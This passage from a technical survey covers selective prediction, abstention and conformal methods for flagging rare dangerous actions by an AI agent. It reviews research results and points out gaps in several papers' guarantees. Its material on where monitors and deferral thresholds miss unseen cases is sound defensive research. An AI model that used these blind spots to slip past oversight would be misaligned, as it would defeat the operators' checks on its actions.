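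The table gives the selective risk of the same system for other mixtures and miss rates.

| Share of unseen cases | Miss rate 0% | Miss rate 80% | Miss rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.000% | 2.009% | 2.011% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.0% | 48% | 54% |

When one input in 10,000 is an unseen case, catching all of these cases instead of none changes the error rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point, which no realistic audit would detect. Selective risk also counts all errors equally. If a missed danger does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, the 80 misses in the example do about 45 times as much harm as the 178 ordinary errors.

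Failures are far easier to see in an even mixture. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) used one in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, an early study of language systems. Their model had learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions came from the collection it was trained on, and half came from one of five others, which included news and trivia questions. Using its own confidence as the score, the model could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier to predict whether the model would be right, using questions from the original collection and from a third collection that was not in the test. This raised the answer rate to 56% at the same accuracy, compared with 75% for a perfect ranking.

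Confidence did badly because the same confidence level corresponded to different accuracy on different questions. When the model was 60% confident, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and about 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Any single threshold was therefore too strict for the familiar half of the test or too lenient for the unfamiliar half. Deferring on every unfamiliar question would not have worked well either, because the model answered 18% to 48% of them correctly, depending on the collection.

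Later work has produced a formula for the best way to combine doubt about an answer with doubt about the input. Language models can also now decline in words, without a separate score. Kamath and colleagues reported the best answer rate that any threshold could achieve on the test questions, but some newer studies set the threshold on one set of questions before testing it on another, as an operator would have to.

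### Deferring on likely errors and on outliers

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the formula for a system that may defer on only a limited share of its inputs. Let c_in be the cost of deferring on an ordinary input and c_out the cost of answering an outlier. A wrong answer to an ordinary input costs 1 − c_in − c_out. As in the background section, q is the probability that the answer is right provided the input belongs to a known class. The best rule is to defer on an input x when

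(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − q) + c_out × P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in.

The ratio P_out(x)/P_in(x) measures how common the input x is among outliers relative to ordinary inputs. If mistakes on ordinary inputs carry no penalty, the rule only detects outliers.

If c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.3, the penalty for an ordinary mistake is 0.6. For an input that never occurs among outliers, the system should answer if its confidence q is above 83%. If the input is a fifth as common among outliers as among ordinary inputs, q has to be above 93%. If it is more than a third as common, the system should defer even when q is 100%. A single confidence threshold cannot do this because the required confidence varies with the input.

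This rule is difficult to apply because the operator has no examples from P_out. Narasimhan and colleagues use a plug-in estimator, which estimates the two parts of the rule separately and puts the estimates into the formula. One version uses only ordinary data and substitutes an existing outlier score for the ratio. This assumes that the score follows the true ratio for outliers, which it may not do for inputs that nobody has seen.

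The other version needs no labelled outliers, but it does need a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment, with ordinary inputs and outliers mixed together, and a small set of inputs that are certainly ordinary. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell ordinary training inputs from the unlabelled mixture. Its output gives an estimate of P_mix(x)/P_in(x), which measures how common each input is in the mixture relative to ordinary data.
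2. Average this ratio over the inputs that are certainly ordinary. Outliers contribute nothing there, so the average estimates w, the share of ordinary inputs in the mixture.
3. Remove the ordinary part: P_out(x)/P_in(x) = (P_mix(x)/P_in(x) − w)/(1 − w).

If 90% of the mixture is ordinary and an input is 1.9 times as common in the mixture as in ordinary data, then it is (1.9 − 0.9)/0.1 = 10 times as common among outliers as in ordinary data, and the system should almost certainly defer. But dividing by the outlier share, 1 − w, magnifies errors when outliers are rare. If one input in 10,000 is an outlier, an error of 0.01 in the first ratio becomes an error of 100 in the result. The second step also fails for requests such as unlocking a phone, where the dangerous version can look exactly like the ordinary one and no input is certainly ordinary.

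In experiments, the results depended heavily on which outliers were available. Narasimhan and colleagues measured the area under a risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, and counted answering an outlier three times as much as misclassifying an ordinary image. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and photographs of places as the outliers, confidence alone scored 0.338. The version that uses a mixture scored 0.305 when the outliers in its mixture were random images, and 0.199 when they were photographs of places, which made up only 10% of the mixture. Results for the version without a mixture varied. In tests on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, one form of it improved the score from 0.218 to 0.149 for one set of outliers and worsened it from 0.325 to 0.378 for another.

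### How language models decline in words

A language model can also abstain by replying that it doesn't know. The operator then has no threshold to set, and the model's tendency to abstain depends on its training and the prompt. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg without mentioning the dog's weight. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

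The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped, without causing many more needless abstentions.

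Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem with reasoning models has persisted. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, whereas the reasoning models tended to do worse at abstaining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs in such models of whether a problem was solvable, but the models' replies did not reflect them. That suggests the fault lies partly in what training rewards, since a model rewarded only for correct answers never does worse by guessing than by abstaining.

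Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, changed the reward. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns c and a mistake earns 0. Standard reinforcement learning with this reward could collapse, leaving a model that always abstained. This happens because the training signal fades as one outcome becomes nearly certain, so a model that has started to abstain on everything gets little push back towards answering. Their method instead maximises

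(1 − c) × log P(correct) + c × log(1 − P(mistake)),

which keeps a strong signal in that situation. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a phrase in each prompt to indicate how cautious to be. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced mistakes from 79.1% of all problems to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

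The selective risk is less impressive. The model answered at most 17.8% of the problems correctly, so at least a third of its answers were still wrong. With an abstention worth 0.8, an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is below a fifth. The caution carried over somewhat to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless abstentions, rose from 0.472 at a low setting to 0.677 at the most cautious one. A standard model of similar size scored 0.590.

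Training a model to abstain can make it abstain more often without improving its judgement about when to do so. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer questions from retrieved documents, including three fine-tuned for abstention. One of these three abstained correctly 87.7% of the time and attempted 73.1% of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been fine-tuned for abstention, matched that abstention rate while attempting 78.7%. The fine-tuned models had moved along the existing trade-off between abstaining correctly and attempting questions without improving on it.

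### Entropy scores and stated thresholds

An operator needs a score on which to set a threshold, and a popular one for language models is semantic entropy. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Ten answers that all name the same city have zero entropy. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy and related scores on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using one set of trivia questions and two sets of medical and biological questions.

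They found many "confidently wrong" answers, which a model repeated so consistently that they had almost no entropy. No threshold on entropy can separate these from correct answers that the model repeats just as consistently. They therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations before it answers to predict whether the answer will be right. For the Qwen model on trivia questions, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 84.4%, and adding the probe raised this to 91.0%.

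Phillips and colleagues also set thresholds for target error rates from 5% to 30% and measured the average gap between the target and the actual error rate on test questions. With semantic entropy alone, the gap averaged 8 percentage points on trivia, 11 on biomedical questions and 41 on the hardest set, though for systems that answered nothing they counted the model's overall error rate as the gap. Adding the probe reduced the gap from 21.5 points to 5.7 for the Gemma model on trivia, but increased it from 19.7 to 38.9 for Qwen on biomedical questions. Small samples probably account for some of these gaps, because the researchers chose each threshold simply by matching the error rate on about 150 calibration questions to the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure would have certified a 5% error rate, at 95% confidence, only if the model had answered at least 99 of those questions without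 a mistake.

Another approach is to tell the model the threshold, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposed. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether open models follow such an instruction. The main experiment used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 versions saved at different stages of training. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold t. An abstention would earn t points, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0.

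At t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored lower than a system that always abstains. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, so the models were responding to the wording and not to the threshold. A given version declined up to 40% of its questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if its confidence in the answer stayed the same.

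The models might have understood the rule but lacked a good estimate of their own accuracy. To check, Moon told them the probability that a particular answer was right and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models did much better, at 0.31 and 0.46, but their abstention on real questions still rose by less than four points between the lowest and highest thresholds. Stronger models may respond more. In an earlier case study that Moon cites, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

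Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. The system asked the model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using labelled questions, and gave the answer only if the probability exceeded t. This guarantees that the answer rate never rises as t increases. With labels from the test questions themselves, the system answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It scored clearly higher than instructing the model to reply "I abstain" at 0.5, but the difference at 0.75 was too small to show which method was better.

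The result depended on where the labels came from. Moon first calibrated the system on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. At t = 0.75, the system answered 29% of questions and scored lower than always abstaining. When Moon calibrated on PopQA and applied the system to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious, but the system still outscored the "I abstain" instruction at t = 0.5.

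Other studies that fixed a threshold on one dataset and used it on another had mixed results:

- In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers kept the error rate roughly on target in another.
- In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe and its threshold worked well when moved between two sets of mathematics problems.
- *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) tried 96 transfers among four question sets. Semantic entropy averaged 64% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and the best score averaged 69%.
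- In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold moved between two sets of general-knowledge questions led the system to answer nothing at all.

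## Conformal methods and what their guarantees cover

The basic conformal method needs only the scores of ordinary actions, whereas selective prediction needs a log in which a person has marked the mistakes. The conformal method turns the ranking argument from the background section into a formal test. It assumes that a new ordinary action is exchangeable with the logged ones, meaning that reordering the data would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition.

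### The conformal p-value

Let n be the number of calibration scores and s the score of a new action. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s)/(n + 1).

Here p is the new action's place in the combined ranking, counted from the top and divided by the number of places. If the action is ordinary, exchangeability makes every place equally likely, so the probability that p ≤ α is at most α. For the example operator, deferring when p ≤ 0.01 gives the same threshold as before, the tenth-highest score (the 990th smallest).

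The guarantee holds for any score, however poor, that the operator fixed without using the calibration set. The operator can even train the score on known past outliers. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) explain in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* that the guarantee still holds because it depends only on the ordinary data. The guarantee fails if the operator tries several models and keeps the one that flags the most new inputs, which severely inflated the false-alarm rate in their experiments.

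An action with a small p-value can still be very likely to be ordinary. Every action that the example system defers has a p-value of 1% or less, yet about 99% of them are ordinary because dangerous actions are so rare. The test bounds only the false-alarm rate. The miss rate is still unknown because dangerous actions need not be exchangeable with the log.

### From the average log to the operator's own

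The 1% is an average over all the logs the operator might have collected. For any one log, the false-alarm rate depends on its tenth-highest score. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes how this rate varies between logs. For logs of 999 actions, it follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, which has a mean of 1% and 95% of its probability between roughly 0.5% and 1.7%. The operator could therefore face from 50 to 170 reviews a day, and about 46% of logs lead to a rate above the budget. The relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), so halving it at the same α takes a log four times as long.

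Bates and colleagues therefore construct calibration-conditional p-values. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of log, these keep the false-alarm rate within its nominal level at every threshold at once. If the operator sets the threshold at the i-th highest of n scores, the true false-alarm rate behaves like the i-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The method uses this fact to compute limits b₁, b₂, …, bₙ in advance, such that with probability 1 − δ the i-th smallest number is at most bᵢ for every i. It then replaces the ordinary p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

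Many series of limits would work, but some raise small p-values much more than others. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, a standard general-purpose inequality adds about 0.04 to every p-value, so none can fall below a 1% threshold. Bates and colleagues use limits that are tight for the smallest p-values, where the decisions are made. These limits raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.0046 and one of 0.025 to about 0.038.

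The stronger guarantees give the example operator higher thresholds. The last column below uses the normal distributions from the earlier example, with the dangerous scores centred on 2.

| Guarantee that false alarms stay within 1% | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average over logs | 10th highest score | 1.0% | 37% |
| For 90% of logs, at this one threshold | 6th highest score | 0.6% | 30% |
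| For 90% of logs, at all thresholds at once | 4th highest score | 0.4% | 26% |

### Many tests and very small p-values

An operator who reviews a day's actions in one batch may care less about the false-alarm rate than about the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged actions that turn out to be safe. The standard way to control this rate at a level α is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values in the batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the actions with the k smallest p-values.

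Conformal p-values from the same log are not independent, because an unusually low set of calibration scores makes all of them smaller. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false-discovery rate, on average over logs, under this kind of dependence. However, the dependence raises the error rate of other procedures, such as Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values in a batch to test whether the batch contains any outliers. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a nominal 5% error rate for Fisher's method becomes 20.5% on average, and about 72% or more for the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues give a correction.

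Conformal methods can also miss rare dangers because a conformal p-value depends only on how a new score ranks against the n calibration scores, so it can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, whether the new score is just above the highest logged one or a thousand times larger. Suppose the operator wants a false-discovery rate of 10% over 10,000 actions a day. The procedure can flag actions with a p-value of 0.001 only if there are at least 100 of them, but an average day has only ten ordinary ones and perhaps one dangerous one. The system therefore almost never flags anything. This satisfies the guarantee, because it wastes almost no reviews, but the system misses almost every dangerous action. To flag a lone action, the procedure would need a p-value of at most 0.00001, which requires a log of at least 99,999 actions.

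Extreme value theory can produce smaller p-values from the same log by assuming a shape for the tail. For a wide class of distributions, the amount y by which a score exceeds a high level v approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(score > v + y, given score > v) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The operator estimates the scale σ and the shape ξ from the highest logged scores, then uses the formula to calculate the threshold. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, a ξ of zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit.

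Suppose the operator fits this curve to the top 50 scores, finds σ = 1, and wants one false alarm in 100,000 ordinary actions. The threshold should then be about 4.1 above v if ξ is −0.2, 8.5 above it if ξ is 0, and 22.5 above it if ξ is 0.2. Fifty scores are too few to distinguish these values reliably, because the standard error of ξ is about 0.14. Assuming ξ is 0 when it is 0.2 produces about 35 times as many false alarms as planned. The opposite mistake sets the threshold far too high, so dangerous actions may pass beneath it. The conformal floor reflects a lack of data about the tail. The fitted curve substitutes an assumption for the missing data, and even a perfect fit would describe only ordinary actions.

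### Dangerous cases hidden in the log

So far the log has contained only ordinary actions. A real log may contain a few dangerous ones that nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analyse this case. If the log has n₀ ordinary actions and n₁ hidden outliers, the false-alarm rate is at most

α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F),

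where F is the expected share of the hidden outliers that score at or below the threshold.

With a good score, F is small and the false-alarm rate falls below α. Suppose five of the 999 logged actions are dangerous and have the five highest scores. The tenth-highest score is then only the fifth highest among the ordinary actions, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.5% instead of 1%. If the score is so poor that all the hidden outliers fall below the threshold, F is 1 and the limit becomes α × (1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)). Even if outliers make up 5% of the log, this raises a 1% limit only to about 1.05%.

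Contamination mostly harms detection. Suppose the score is perfect, so every dangerous action scores above every ordinary one, but 20 dangerous actions are hidden in the log. The threshold, set at the tenth-highest score, then falls in the middle of the dangerous actions' scores. A new dangerous action of the same kind has only a 10 in 21 chance of exceeding it, so the miss rate is about 52%, compared with zero for a clean log. The operator would see no false alarms and might conclude that the system is working well.

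Discarding the most suspicious entries removes ordinary actions too. If the operator deletes the 50 highest-scoring actions and all of them were ordinary, the new threshold is the 60th highest of the original scores and the false-alarm rate rises to 6%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label a small number of the highest-scoring entries, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. In their experiments on real data, this recovered much of the lost detection without inflating the false-alarm rate. An operator who believes the log is clean can also use this labelling to check that belief with little effort.

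### Labels that nobody has seen

Conformal methods can also give a set of possible answers, called a conformal prediction set. They test each candidate label and keep those whose p-value exceeds α. If the data are exchangeable, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, but only if the true label is among the candidates.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, study the case where the next label may be one that has never been observed. A prediction set built from observed labels cannot contain a new label, so its coverage cannot exceed the probability that the next label has been seen before. In their example, a standard model of label frequencies gives a new label with probability θ/(θ + n), where n is the number of observations and θ controls how often new labels appear. With θ = 100 and n = 100, the next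 label has a 50% chance of being new, so a set with a nominal 90% guarantee contains the true label at most 50% of the time.

Their remedy adds a "joker" to the set, a placeholder for every label not yet seen, unless a test rules out a new label. The test goes back to Good and Turing's estimate of the chance of meeting a new species, which is the share of observations whose species has appeared exactly once. Exchangeability explains why this works. If the next label is new, it occurs exactly once in the combined sample of n + 1 labels, and it is as likely to come last as any other label that occurs once. If M₁ labels occur exactly once in the original n, the conformal version of the estimate is

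p = (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1).

Suppose the operator's log records 999 requests by type, and 49 types occur once. The p-value for "the next request is of a new type" is (49 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 5%, whatever the request looks like. Xie and colleagues refine this by scoring how much each request resembles the frequent types and counting only the one-off requests that score at least as high as the new one. A request that looks very familiar can then have a p-value as low as 1/1,000, and the system leaves the joker (the label for a new type) out of its prediction set.

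The test bounds the share of all inputs that belong to a new class but for which the system rules one out. This is closer to a miss rate than anything else in this section, but it has the same weakness as selective risk. If fewer than 1% of inputs belong to new classes, a system with a 1% limit could miss all of them and still meet it.

The guarantee also depends heavily on exchangeability. Xie and colleagues assume that familiar and new labels come from the same source, unlike in outlier detection, where outliers come from a different one. The assumption holds for a botanist who keeps sampling the same forest, but not for an operator whose agent meets a kind of attack invented after the log ended. The operator can't use the count of one-off requests to estimate how often that attack will occur.

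### Conformal risk control

The methods above control rates of particular events. *Conformal Risk Control*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022), extends the idea to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Let the loss be 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it defers or answers correctly. With n labelled examples, the operator proceeds as follows:

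1. For each possible threshold, add up the losses on the n examples.
2. Add 1, the worst possible loss on the next input.
3. Divide by n + 1.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which the result is at most α.

If the operator also knew the loss on the next input, they could choose the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 inputs was at most α. Because the inputs are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next one would then be at most α. The real procedure uses the largest possible value in place of the unknown loss, so its threshold is the same or lower. Lowering the threshold cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

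With 999 examples and α = 1%, the operator may accept up to nine wrong answers in the calibration set. The loss can instead count false alarms, which fall as the threshold rises. The same calculation then allows nine deferred actions and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which is also the conformal threshold.

The guarantee bounds the average share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer. This differs from selective risk, which is the share of answers that are wrong. A system that answers 5% of its inputs can meet a 1% limit while getting a fifth of those answers wrong. The method does not apply directly to selective risk, because selective risk can rise when the system becomes more cautious. This happens if the system withholds some correct answers but still gives all the wrong ones.

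### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, drops the requirement that caution must reduce the loss. It treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis, "this threshold is unsafe", and uses one only after rejecting that hypothesis. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, apply it to selective risk in language models that choose among listed options:

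1. Split the labelled data in half. Use the first half to fit the score and propose candidate thresholds.
2. Order the candidates from the strictest to the most permissive.
3. On the second half, calculate an upper bound on the error rate among the answers at the strictest threshold, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is below the target, move to the next candidate. Stop at the first failure.
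5. Use the last threshold that passed, or defer on everything if none did.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure also tests several thresholds, but has to divide δ among them. Call a threshold unsafe if its true error rate is above the target. Testing in a fixed order makes the division unnecessary, because the procedure can return an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. For a target of 1% and a δ of 5%, a threshold can therefore pass with 299 answers and no mistakes, compared with 528 under Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure for a log of 999 answers.

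The drawback is that an early failure ends the search. If the strictest candidate answers only 200 questions, it cannot pass that test even with a perfect record, and the operator never reaches the later candidates that could. In one run by Saeed and colleagues, the strictest candidate failed although later ones would have passed.

The result bounds the selective risk on inputs from the same distribution as the calibration data, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. Conformal risk control bounds only the average risk over calibration sets, so the risk for a particular calibration set may exceed the limit.

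### Conformal abstention in language models

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) applied conformal risk control to language models to bound the probability that a model both answers and is wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that operators can already observe how often a model answers, and would find it more useful to know how often its answers are right.

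Xu and colleagues set the threshold at a quantile of the calibration scores. If the operator wants the model to answer 40% of questions, this guarantees an answer rate between 40% and 40% plus 1/(n + 1). They then combine three quantities to bound the accuracy of the answers from below:

(share of correct answers that the model keeps) × (overall accuracy) / (answer rate).

The formula is Bayes' rule, but the argument has a gap because Xu and colleagues treat the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 500 of 1,000 calibration questions, and the threshold keeps 400 answers, of which 320 are correct. The observed accuracy of the kept answers is 80%, and the supposed lower bound is 79.6%. The sampling error on 400 answers is about two percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be below the bound. The guarantee on the answer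 rate does not have this problem.

Their score is the more persuasive part of the work. It uses the model's internal activations to measure how strongly stored knowledge changed the course of an answer. On a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than eight other scores on all six question sets. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 86%, compared with 70% for the next best score. On a set of common-sense questions, the difference was only 72% to 71%.

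Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, bound selective risk with a proper allowance for sampling error. Their theorem covers a grid of K thresholds fixed in advance, each tested at confidence 1 − δ/K, and selects the most permissive one that passes. It does not cover the algorithm they list, which tries every calibration score as a threshold, tests each at the uncorrected level δ, and continues after failures. They justify this as a form of fixed-sequence testing, but that method has to stop at the first failure. Here it would stop immediately, because a threshold that answers only one question can never pass.

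In tests with seven models, error rates mostly stayed below their targets. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, got 16.8% of common-sense questions wrong when it answered them all. With a target of 5%, it answered 66% of them and got 4.4% of those wrong. For one weaker model, the procedure found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. A valid procedure can produce a result like this because the guarantee limits the share of all calibration sets that yield a bad threshold, and sets that yield no threshold count among them. When few sets yield a threshold, many of those thresholds may have passed by luck.

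### When deployment differs from calibration

All these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the calibration data. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, relaxes this for covariate shift, a change in which inputs arrive while the correct answer to each stays the same. It gives each input x a weight w(x) equal to its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in calibration. The p-value becomes

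p = (total weight of calibration inputs that score at least s + w(x)) / (total weight of all calibration inputs + w(x)).

Suppose the log contains 900 file edits and 99 database commands, and the agent moves to a team where half of all ordinary actions are database commands. Each edit then has a weight of about 0.56 and each database command a weight of about 5, so a logged database command counts as much as about nine edits. The test again bounds the false-alarm rate, now for the new team's ordinary actions.

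The operator has to know the weights or estimate them from a sample of deployment inputs. No such sample exists for unseen cases, and the weight is infinite for a kind of action that never occurs in calibration. As w(x) grows, the p-value approaches 1, so the test classifies a completely new kind of action as ordinary and never defers on it. This is consistent with the weighting, which assumes that such actions are a normal part of the new distribution, but it makes the method useless for catching them. With prediction sets, the same infinite weight makes the set include every label, which at least signals that the prediction is uninformative.

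The certificate from Liu and colleagues assumes that all weights are finite. The method estimates a weight for each of the operator's groups of inputs. It then calculates two bounds for every threshold on a list the operator chose in advance. The first is an upper bound on the reweighted error rate among the answers, with an allowance for mistakes in the weights. The second is a lower bound on the answer rate, calculated from unlabelled deployment inputs. If no threshold satisfies the limits on both rates, the method issues no certificate and reports which limit failed.

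An audit by Liu and colleagues shows how much the allowance for uncertainty matters. A simple method that treated the estimated weights as exact issued certificates in all 1,024 simulated conditions, and in 662 of them it was wrong significantly more often than it should have been. A weighted conformal method, which was not designed to guarantee both limits together, issued certificates in 40 conditions and failed in all 40. Allowing for the uncertainty takes more data. In one setting, the cautious method needed about a million examples to certify every time, compared with about 16,000 for a version given the exact weights.

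More data would not always help. Liu and colleagues tested a move from Wikipedia passages to news articles, requiring an error rate of at most 10% and an answer rate of at least 60%. The method certified nothing in 1,000 trials with Llama-3-8B and 1,000 with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Using the correct answers afterwards, they estimated that at a 10% error rate Llama could answer only 5% of the questions and DeepSeek 21%. By these estimates, neither model could have met both requirements. The plug-in method had certified Llama in 99.9% of trials, with an actual error rate of about 28%.

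Saeed and colleagues prepare for shifts that nobody can describe in advance by certifying two thresholds, one on ordinary data and one on two "proxy" shifts (a set of science questions and a set of texts labelled by emotion). If an input looks unfamiliar, or if a monitor detects a change in the stream, their system uses the stricter threshold. Each threshold has a Learn-then-Test guarantee for the data used to certify it. They state that no guarantee is possible for other shifts, and they report how often the system exceeded its target on those.

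The tests used two models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on nine shifted sets of questions, with three training runs each. At a target error rate of 10%, the smaller model exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests and the larger one in 6. Using the ordinary threshold for every input would have produced the same counts. The switch to a stricter threshold achieved little partly because the proxy threshold was not always the stricter one. Distance from ordinary data was also a poor guide to errors, with an AUROC of 54% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger.

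Applying the stricter threshold to every input worked better. It reduced the counts to 3 and 2, while the larger model's answer rate fell from 60% to 53%. Saeed and colleagues found this rule only when they analysed the results, and they say it still needs confirmation.

One of their tests comes close to the problem of unseen cases. They removed the correct option from each question, so every answer was wrong and the system should always have deferred. It deferred on 40% of these questions with the smaller model and 41% with the larger. Across the larger model's three training runs, that rate ranged from 14% to 72%.

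## Stand-ins for the cases that are missing

Saeed and colleagues deleted the right answers from their test questions to create cases on which the system should always defer. Such cases are stand-ins for the ones that nobody has. An operator can use stand-ins to train a score, tune its settings or estimate the miss rate.

Poor stand-ins do limited damage if the operator uses them only to build the score. The threshold still comes from ordinary data, so the limit on false alarms holds, but the system catches fewer dangerous cases. Using stand-ins to estimate the miss rate is riskier. If a system catches all of 299 independently drawn stand-ins, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of stand-ins of that kind. This is a safe estimate for the unseen dangerous cases only if the system catches at least as large a share of them as of the stand-ins. Each kind of stand-in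 needs a different assumption to justify this comparison.

| Stand-in | Assumption about the unseen cases |
|---|---|
| Classes held out of training | They differ from ordinary inputs at least as much as one known class differs from the others |
| Noise, or perturbed ordinary inputs | They affect the model in the same way as noise or perturbations do |
| Collected outlier datasets | They resemble the collected data in whatever the detector learns to notice |
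| Outliers generated in feature space | The model represents them as lying outside the known classes |
| Unlabelled deployment traffic | They are already arriving in useful numbers, and later ones will be similar |
| Examples written by a language model | Someone can describe them in advance, and real cases share the written ones' telltale features |

### Holding out known classes

Many OOD detectors have settings of their own besides the threshold, and researchers usually choose these with the help of some OOD dataset. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, show that the choice of dataset matters. On OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks, the ranking of several leading detectors changed with the tuning data. Their own method needs only the data on which the classifier was trained:

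1. Pick M of the training classes at random and set them aside.
2. Retrain the network on the other classes.
3. Draw several tuning sets, each with equal numbers of images from the retained and the held-out classes.
4. Repeat with other random choices of M classes.
5. Search for the detector settings with the highest AUROC, averaged over all the retrained networks and tuning sets.
6. Do this for several values of M, test each result on newly drawn tuning sets, and keep the settings from the best M.
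7. Use those settings with the original network, which trained on every class.

Averaging over splits makes the result depend less on which classes were left out. Holding out more classes (a larger M) helps the detector learn what unknown inputs can look like, but if M is too large, the retrained networks no longer resemble the original.

Step 6 is the weakest part of the procedure. It scores each value of M on that value's own held-out classes, so a value can score best because its classes were easy to detect. The new tuning sets also come from the same classes and networks as the old ones. In practice, the loss in performance was small. For one detector on ImageNet, the procedure held out 150 classes and reached an average AUROC of 86.4%, while holding out 50 would have given 87.3%.

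Mondal and colleagues compared held-out classes with two other stand-ins: images of random noise, and ordinary images with tiny changes that increase the classifier's error. They tuned five detectors. ReAct caps large activations inside the network, ASH removes small ones, and KNN measures the distance to an input's K-th nearest neighbour in the training data. These three have one setting each. VRA and PLF reshape the activations in more complicated ways and have three and seven settings, respectively. The table totals the times held-out classes gave the best AUROC of the three stand-ins.

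| Detector | Settings | CIFAR, out of 12 tests | ImageNet, out of 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| ASH | 1 | 4 | 0 |
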